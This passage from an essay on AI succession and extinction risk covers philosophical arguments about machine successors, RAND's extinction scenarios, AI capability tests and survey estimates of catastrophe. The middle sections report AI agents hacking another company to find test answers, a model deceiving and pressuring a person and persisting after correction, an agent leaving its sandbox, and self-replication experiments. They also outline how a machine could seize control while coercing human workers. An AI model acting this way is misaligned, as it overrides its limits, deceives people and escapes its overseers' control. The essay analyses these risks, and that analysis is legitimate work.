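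Shiller imagines that the last humans could be happy in the company of their artificial descendants. They would need the machines' help, because a shrinking population has many old people and few young ones to look after them. But they would then depend completely on the machines' kindness, and could no longer back out if the machines turned out differently from what their creators had hoped.

### What a better substitute cannot cancel

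Even if the successors were conscious and nobody objected, something of value might still disappear with humanity. *Alignment and succession* illustrates this with an engineered forest that has peaches and walnuts on easily climbed trees, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and wolves that never attack people. The author would like such a forest to exist, but would not want it to replace the natural ones. People can prefer to keep what they already have without thinking it is the best of its kind.

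The philosopher Johann Frick defends a similar view about humanity. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the proper response to something valuable is to preserve it rather than to produce as much value as possible. Someone who loves a painting, for example, would not burn it to make room for a slightly better one. Frick's view explains why extinction would be a loss even if it harmed no one. However, it does not require a large population, and a few well-protected communities might be enough.

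Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues that we depend on future people more than we realise. He asks us to imagine that everyone has become infertile but no one will die early. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or writing books, because these activities get part of their point from humanity outliving us. He calls this survival of humanity after our own deaths the "afterlife".

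John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's idea to argue that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife and so make our lives more meaningful. The argument works better for some activities than others. A mathematician might be delighted to have machines continue her work, but a cancer researcher gains little from successors who cannot get cancer. Parents who hoped for grandchildren might not regard a robot as a substitute. Danaher's argument also gives us a reason to create artificial offspring alongside human children, but no reason to stop having children.

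Shiller suspects that attachment to humanity is a bias like racism or sexism. The comparison is unfair in one important respect, because a racist employer wrongs the people he turns away, while a couple who have a human child wrong no artificial creature by failing to create it. Parents also love their own children more than other people's without thinking them better, and few of us call this a prejudice. Once conscious machines existed, we would owe them decent treatment whatever they were made of, but we could treat them decently without handing the Earth over to them.

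### What competition might select

Even excellent successors might not stay excellent. Bostrom uses the word "whimper" for a civilisation that gradually evolves until the things we value have completely or almost disappeared. One example is a race to colonise space, won by those who use all their resources to send out more colonists. In a companion paper on evolution, he describes minds that hand over one function after another to efficient specialised programs, until no one is left to enjoy anything.

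A small disadvantage in growth becomes a large one if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose two groups of machines start out equal. One spends part of its income on music and friendship and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends everything on growth and grows by 10 per cent. After a century the second group is about two and a half times as large as the first. After a thousand years, if nothing stops them, it is more than 9,000 times as large. Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems applies here too, but over much longer periods and with no human customers left to prefer a friendly product.

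Moravec admitted that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" of the machines' future, but he was optimistic about the result. Superintelligent beings could remember how billions of others had behaved, so those with a reputation for honesty would find more trading partners than cheats would. He also expected them to have a rarely altered "constitution" that kept their basic principles stable while the rest of their design changed. This is a reasonable argument that machines would keep honesty and cooperation, which are useful to nearly everybody, but it is much less convincing for joy or a love of music. Alexander similarly says that any machine would have a reason to study physics, even one that cared only about paperclips, whereas art might not arise from every goal.

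On the other hand, evolution produced creatures who enjoy music without anybody planning it, and consciousness may be useful for thinking. The machines might also agree to limit competition among themselves. Bostrom thought such competition could be impossible to stop once it had begun, so preventing it would require strong coordination at an early stage. Sutton wants decentralised AI with no common purpose, which would leave the successors with little protection against this kind of decline.

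### Decline, violence and merger compared

The way humanity is replaced matters as much as its successor. Humanity might shrink voluntarily over three centuries, machines might kill everyone, or people might gradually turn themselves into machines. A fair comparison assumes that each leads to the same civilisation of conscious, flourishing machines.

| Route | Total welfare | Interests of people now alive | Attachment to humanity |
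|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary decline | High, but slow to arrive | Mostly safe, though many would miss having grandchildren | Humanity ends by choice, but still ends |
| Violent replacement | Possibly the highest, because it is quickest | As bad as possible | Humanity ends against its will |
| Gradual merger | High if the new minds flourish | Possibly the best, if people survive the change and can refuse it | Depends on how much of human life continues |

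The surprising entry is the total welfare of violent replacement. Suppose the resources people use today could support 100 billion machines whose lives are as good as ours. If the human population declined voluntarily at a steady rate over the three centuries, people would use half of those resources on average, leaving room for 50 billion machines. Killing everyone at the start would make room for another 50 billion over the same period, adding 15 trillion years of life. It would destroy about 1.2 trillion years of human life, since the human population would otherwise have averaged 4 billion. Measured by total welfare alone, killing everyone would therefore be much better than a voluntary decline.

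Shiller would reject this, because his principle applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small. But then the successor view cannot rest on the successors' welfare alone. It also has to assume that existing people have a claim that much larger benefits to others do not override. This raises the question of whether that claim covers only their lives or also their wish to have descendants.

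Voluntary decline would respect people's lives, so it would satisfy anyone who objects only to killing. Frick would still object, because humanity would go extinct.

Merger seems to offer the most to people now alive, since it might let them live much longer. Bostrom noted that if a good future must include as many of today's people as possible, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He left open whether we should define a good future that way. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec describes how a person's mind might be transferred to a machine. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that imitates it, checks that the program behaves like the layer, and then removes the layer. It repeats this until the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body.

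Moravec hoped the patient would survive the gradual procedure as the same person, since the train of thought never breaks. But in *The Age of Robots* he suggested that voters might let one copy of a person stay on Earth while another left for space. If a copy can exist alongside the original, making one does not show that the original would survive an operation that destroys the brain.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that our best hope was a successful merge with machines, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. The article argues that the technology's owners are unlikely to share it with everyone, and that minds without bodies would be so unlike us that they would form a new species. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to treating merger as the safe alternative, since many who reject rule by alien machines still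 want transformed versions of people to replace our biological species.

Torres is right that merging with machines can be a form of replacement. But people may care less about belonging to a biological species than about their families, friendships and traditions, some of which could survive a gradual change. Much depends on whether people who refuse to merge can go on living as they do now. If they can, merger adds a new kind of person and humanity continues alongside it. But if they lose their work and land because they cannot compete with minds that think 10,000 times faster, they are in the same position as people displaced by ordinary machines.

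## Whether machines could end humanity and do without people

Moravec, Sutton and Shiller all imagine machines that can look after themselves. Nobody has built one, and people who fear a takeover disagree with their critics about how soon anyone could. They also disagree about whether a machine could kill everyone, which is a separate ability. If a machine killed everyone and its power supply failed a month later, humans would be extinct but nothing would have replaced them. A machine that could mine, build and repair everything it needed would not need people, but it still might not be able to kill them all.

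### RAND's three scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could wipe out humanity in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a disaster that killed billions of people and ended civilisation as extinction, because the survivors might recover.

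The team looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Nuclear war seemed the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. The resulting fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND thought strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing any use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision to launch.

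A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. His team thought that a combination of diseases might be that deadly to the people it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and could not rule it out.

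Recovery may be harder than the number of survivors suggests. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have a hundred people left, most of them strangers and few able to farm. RAND researchers acknowledge that a small population in a ruined society could easily die out in the next natural disaster. They also note that an AI could combine methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone.

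The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND's researchers call this a true extinction threat. To carry it out, an AI would have to direct chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from governments until it had finished. The researchers could not say what AI would contribute to such a plot.

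In all three scenarios, they concluded, the AI would need four things:

1. *An objective.* It would have to aim at human extinction.
2. *Physical reach.* It would need control over the machinery that creates the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. *Independence.* It would have to keep working after the people who maintain it were dead, because it would still have survivors to find.
4. *Deception.* It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing.

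Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it. He says someone might build an AI with all four of the capabilities it would need, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits, but whether those benefits are worth the risk is a judgement that his scenarios do not settle.

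The study is less reassuring than its hypothesis suggests. "Conclusively" sets a very high standard, and a threat can be serious long before anyone can prove that it would kill everyone. The team also considered only three known dangers. It could hardly have assessed inventions that nobody has thought of, but a superintelligence might come up with some. However, an argument that relies on unknown inventions doesn't explain how extinction would happen. This is a weakness in the case for alarm, and Coxon has admitted that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

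### Control before extinction

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

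One reader answered that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is a fair defence, but it means the study is not evidence against a takeover. The Observatory's point also weakens RAND's list of requirements. A machine that already ran the chemical industry would not have to hide what it was making. It might not even need to aim at extinction, just as loggers do not aim to wipe out orangutans.

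The Dutch example also shows how much a conqueror depends on people. When the bombs fell on Rotterdam, a German army was already in the country, and for the rest of the war the occupiers relied on Dutch farmers, clerks and railway workers. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike to help the Allies. The Germans blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people. They also brought in their own crews to run the trains they most needed, which an AI without capable robots could not do.

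### What people still do for machines

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and employs more than 80,000 people. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and engineers spend months assembling and adjusting it.

Earlier stages of the supply chain involve more manual work. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, whose mines supply most of the very pure quartz that chipmakers use in melting silicon. The mines stopped production until workers had repaired the damage. The same storm cut off electricity to millions of customers, and some 50,000 workers came from across the United States and Canada to restore it. A data centre can run on its own generators for a while, but people have to deliver the fuel.

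The computers also break down. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the job with little human help in nearly every case, so machines can already do much of the supervision, but the software could not replace broken chips.

Robots now do some of the physical work. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, though it still employs about one and a half million people. The American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in 2025, and that the forearm failed more often than any other part.

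All these robots do a few kinds of job in places people have arranged for them, and people repair them when they fail. After a hurricane, a line worker has to get past a blocked road to a damaged substation, work out what is wrong and improvise a repair with whatever parts are on the truck. No robot in 2026 is known to be able to do that.

To do without people, machines would have to do every essential job, because a supply chain fails if any link is missing. Robots that could do 99 per cent of the work of making a chip still couldn't make one without people. But the gap could close quickly once robots became good enough. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, so the world could probably build robots in huge numbers if a good design existed, and AI might help to find one.

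### Why a machine that needs people would keep them

According to the argument from goals, almost any capable machine has a reason to protect its electricity supply. For now, this means protecting the people who provide it, because a machine that killed everyone would lose its power. RAND makes this point about a pandemic, in which the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly fail before the AI could kill the last survivors.

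AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it will kill everyone in the near future. Anyone who expects extinction by the end of the decade has to believe either that robots will learn to run an industrial economy in little more than three years, or that a machine will kill us even though it cannot keep running without us.

The second possibility could happen in two ways. A machine might have a goal it could achieve before the power failed, so what happened afterwards would hardly affect that goal. It might also be wrong about what it needs. Few people outside the industry had heard of Spruce Pine before the flood, and a machine that had learned about the economy mostly from text could overlook something equally important.

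Dependence also protects only the people whom the machine needs. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 100 million workers could keep its mines, power stations and factories going. Dependence would then give the machine no reason to keep the other eight billion people alive. Even the workers would have no guarantee of decent treatment, since slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still mistreated them. Butler compared our future to that of the horse, but most working horses disappeared once we had tractors.

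A machine planning to do without people could wait until robots were able to replace them. Until then, it would have a reason to behave well and to help companies build better robots, which they are eager to do anyway. This does not show that any machine has such a plan, but it does mean that machines' present dependence on people is a poor guarantee of people's safety in the future.

An AI might not have to wait until robots could do everything, because its existing equipment would last for some time. If it controlled a million chips and 10 per cent of those still working failed each year, it would have about 350,000 after ten years. Solar panels can last for decades. The AI would have to keep enough of its power and cooling working while a small number of robots built more robots and then the factories to make new chips. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and no experiment has come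 close to testing it.

A machine could take control even if it still needed people to survive. It could leave miners and engineers at their jobs, pay them, and threaten anyone who refused to work. Workers could resist by going on strike or cutting off the power, but they would have to agree to act together, and cutting the power would also leave them without electricity.

### What tests of skill have found

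Until a machine has robots, it needs people to carry out physical tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

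AI made no clear difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. If AI had no effect, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

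| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a large effect. The results for the central tasks are compatible with anything between AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to find it less helpful, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

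The trial shows that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, compared with those using only the internet. Most of this advantage disappeared in the laboratory. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and an AI that needed laboratory work would do better to hire an expert than to train a beginner. Even a large benefit to beginners would not come close to being enough for RAND's scenario, in which someone also has to reach every isolated community on Earth.

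Other tests concern whether AI systems could escape their operators by copying themselves to other computers. AISI uses simplified versions of the tasks this would involve, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at the early stages than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try without instructions. It also warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to.

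Models have improved since then. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported that models often succeeded when told to copy AI systems onto deliberately weak test machines. Because the models were following instructions, the result does not show whether they would try this on their own. A real company would also have better defences and might notice the intruder. The copies would still run on computers that people maintain, so copying itself would not free an AI from needing human labour. It would, however, make the AI much harder to switch off, because people would have to find every copy.

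Skill at breaking into computers matters for RAND's second requirement, since computers control much of the world's machinery. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that these results do not show how models would perform against companies that defend themselves.

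Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to take over the internet and do billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even if he is right, such an attack would fall well short of causing human extinction. Agents that brought down the electricity grid would also cut off their own power.

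### What AI agents did without permission

In 2026 several companies found that their agents had done things nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. METR, a research group that independently examined the agents' behaviour, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

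On either account, the agents were trying to do well in a test, and there is no sign that they aimed to harm or replace anyone. People who fear a takeover can reply that the argument from goals doesn't require such an aim. The agents treated another company's security as an obstacle to a better score, which is a small example of what Hinton fears. But this example is not evidence that the behaviour would extend to killing people, or that the agents would have kept pursuing any goal after the test ended.

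A more worrying case came from a test at AISI in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it tried to trick a real person into approving malicious software and invented identities to pressure them, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic said the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it received a message that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company added that its newer models were less likely to behave like this.

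Here the model kept going after a correction, which is closer to what people mean by a loss of control. But the circumstances were unusual. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI deliberately removes many of the restrictions that public versions of a model have. AISI staff stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents had acted against real systems in only a small number of runs. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October.

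Other incidents did not involve hacking. In July one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. The incident shows that a system can interfere with the outside world without being very clever, being hostile or seeking power.

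It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) covered unauthorised actions by models from both companies. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that by 10 September Anthropic had found a fourth case in which a model entered someone else's systems without authorisation. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though some may turn out to be trivial.

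California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Neither figure comes with the total number of test runs, so nobody can tell whether the agents misbehaved alarmingly often or only in rare accidents.

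The complaint also says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had improved its security, an agent left its restricted environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. The delay seems to have done little harm in this case, but two hours would be a long time if the agent were copying itself.

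Careless security at the companies may explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The companies had trained them to complete difficult tasks, and some agents continued when the permitted methods failed. Nobody has yet shown that an agent tried to remove people from power or to keep itself running for months after its task had ended. Nor has anyone shown that an agent could keep operating without the people who run its computers.

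### Evidence that should change minds

People who doubt that a takeover is possible should become more worried if an agent in ordinary use kept copies of itself running for weeks while its operators tried to remove them, or if a system pursued the same unauthorised aim across many unrelated tasks. The second would suggest a lasting goal rather than just excessive persistence at one job. Another break-in during a hacking test should not change many minds, because both sides already expect them.

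Physical tests could provide evidence of whether machines can survive without people. A company could keep people out of a small data centre and see how long robots kept it working. If the robots kept it running for a year by replacing failed parts, that would be impressive, though the parts would still come from human suppliers. It would be much more significant if robots could make and repair other robots from raw materials, with no people on site. If they still needed constant human help after ten years of heavy investment, machines replacing humanity altogether would look much more distant, though machines taking control from people might not.

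Fear of a takeover should ease if unauthorised actions became rarer as models grew more capable, provided that companies reported them honestly and gave the models just as many opportunities. It would also be reassuring if researchers repeatedly gave models a realistic chance to escape or seize resources and the models did not take it. But a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, as AISI found in a few cases. Good behaviour would therefore be much stronger evidence if researchers could also inspect the model's internal workings and confirm that it had mistaken the test for a real opportunity.

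## How the estimates compare and what they imply for spending

Most of those tests are years away, so anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to rely on guesses about the danger. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have been making them for more than two decades. Their guesses for this century range from well under 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

### Bostrom's ranking and the 2008 survey

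In 2002 Bostrom roughly ranked sudden disasters by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulated universe and badly programmed superintelligence. Engineered disease was fifth, and asteroids and comets tenth. He meant the ranking as a basis for discussion and gave no probabilities, so he might have thought badly programmed superintelligence was almost as likely as misuse of nanotechnology or a thousand times less likely.

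In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave numerical estimates about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answer to each question, meaning that half the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction divided by 1 billion dead |
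|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |

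AI's place in the ranking depends on the number of deaths considered. It ranked seventh of eight risks for killing a million people, but tied for first for causing extinction. As the last column shows, respondents rated extinction from AI as likely as a billion deaths from it (5/5). For engineered pandemics, extinction was a fifth as likely as a billion deaths (2/10), and for nuclear war, a tenth (1/10). Read loosely, these ratios suggest that respondents expected most pandemics and nuclear wars to leave survivors, but thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. This fits the argument that an AI, unlike a virus, could plan and search for survivors.

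Equal medians for the chance of a billion deaths from AI and the chance of extinction don't show that respondents thought the first would certainly lead to the second. Suppose three people take the survey. Anna puts the chance of a billion deaths at 4 per cent and the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. Ben answers 5 per cent to both questions, and Carla answers 20 and 10 per cent. Both medians are 5 per cent, so their ratio is 1. But Anna thinks that only a quarter of such disasters would kill everyone, and Carla thinks that half would. To measure this belief, researchers have to ask about it directly or divide each person's chance of extinction by their chance of a billion deaths before combining the results.

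The 2008 figures have other weaknesses. The AI question covered deaths from all AI incidents, while the pandemic question covered only the single worst outbreak. Nuclear wars appear twice, once on their own and once among all wars. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. They warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

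### Ord and the tournament of 2022

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These figures were his own judgements, and existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction. According to Broad and Metz, he wrote more recently that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen. He thought a lot had changed in AI and pandemics, but found it unclear whether the overall risk from either had risen or fallen.

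The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on the dangers in question, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in predicting events up to two years ahead. Participants could earn money by persuading one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

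The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the experts gave a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, despite financial incentives.

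Both groups still thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074 per cent. There was much less agreement with Ord about the other dangers. He considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to end humanity. AI's top ranking is therefore more consistent than the order of the other risks, at least among people who have spent months thinking about extinction.

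### Newer estimates

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, but the results came out only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, which was pulled up by a minority of very high answers. The question received 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the survey. The researchers answered well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

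Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is an opinion about policy, and someone could hold it even if they put the risk at 2 per cent.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so the figure covers every cause.

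The respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought a permanent loss of control much more likely. Another did not count a future in which people deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many human values as disempowerment. Supporters and opponents of such a handover could therefore predict the same future but give this survey different estimates.

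The most useful current figures come from a panel that gave forecasts in May and June 2026, because it considered AI together with other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes how AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, again meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They made estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

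The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. The estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, assuming rapid progress, was 15 per cent. The institute also divided each expert's figure for AI by that expert's figure for all causes, which avoids the problem with the 2008 ratios. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid, but about 30 per cent if it was slow, so whether AI is the greatest danger depends heavily on how fast one expects it to improve.

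MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered only AI and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. With sensible, affordable precautions, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

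The Delphi study's findings sound far worse than the forecasting panel's, but its threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The forecasting panel's threshold was more than 800 million deaths, and its median expert put the chance of AI causing that by 2030 at between 0.08 and 1 per cent.

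| Date and respondents | Outcome | Horizon | AI | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, conference participants (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | Engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1% |
| 2020, Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | Engineered pandemic 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% |
| 2022, superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear war 0.074%, engineered disease 0.01% |
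| 2022, experts in the same tournament | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 3% | Nuclear war 0.55% |
| December 2024, AI researchers (SMARTmania) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 10% | – |
| Late 2025, 272 experts (MIT) | For example, 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks | – |
| February 2026, 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | – | All causes including AI 25% |
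| May–June 2026, AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | All causes including AI 15% (rapid) |

### Why the figures resist comparison

The table repeatedly lists 10 per cent, but the figure means something different almost every time. Even within one survey, estimates can vary greatly with the level of harm being considered. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but a 1 to 5 per cent chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

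Time limits and conditions cause similar confusion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates from AI researchers. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, or about 33 per cent a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but gave no period. That would be nearly 7 per cent a year over a decade, but 0.7 per cent a year over a century. Periods can also change when estimates are reported. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave Hubinger's period as "the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary, making it about six years shorter in the summary.

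A pandemic that AI helped to cause can be counted twice, once under AI and once under pandemics. Suppose the risk from AI is 5 per cent, the risk from pandemics is 4 per cent, and half of the pandemic risk comes from viruses designed with AI. If both figures include those viruses, adding them gives 9 per cent, although the true total is 7 per cent (ignoring the small chance of two separate disasters). Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI would be involved in so much that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate. The share of risk attributed to AI therefore depends partly on how disasters are classified. Benthall, for example, would count an AI-designed virus as a biological risk.

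The measure that would prevent the disaster matters more for spending. Better checks on DNA orders would reduce the risk from such a virus whichever column it was in, but they would do little about an AI that took control of a country's computers.

Nearly all the respondents also chose to take part, and people who think a danger is imaginary seldom build a career on it or attend conferences about it. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The median estimate of the experts who stayed is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe, though those who stayed may still be right.

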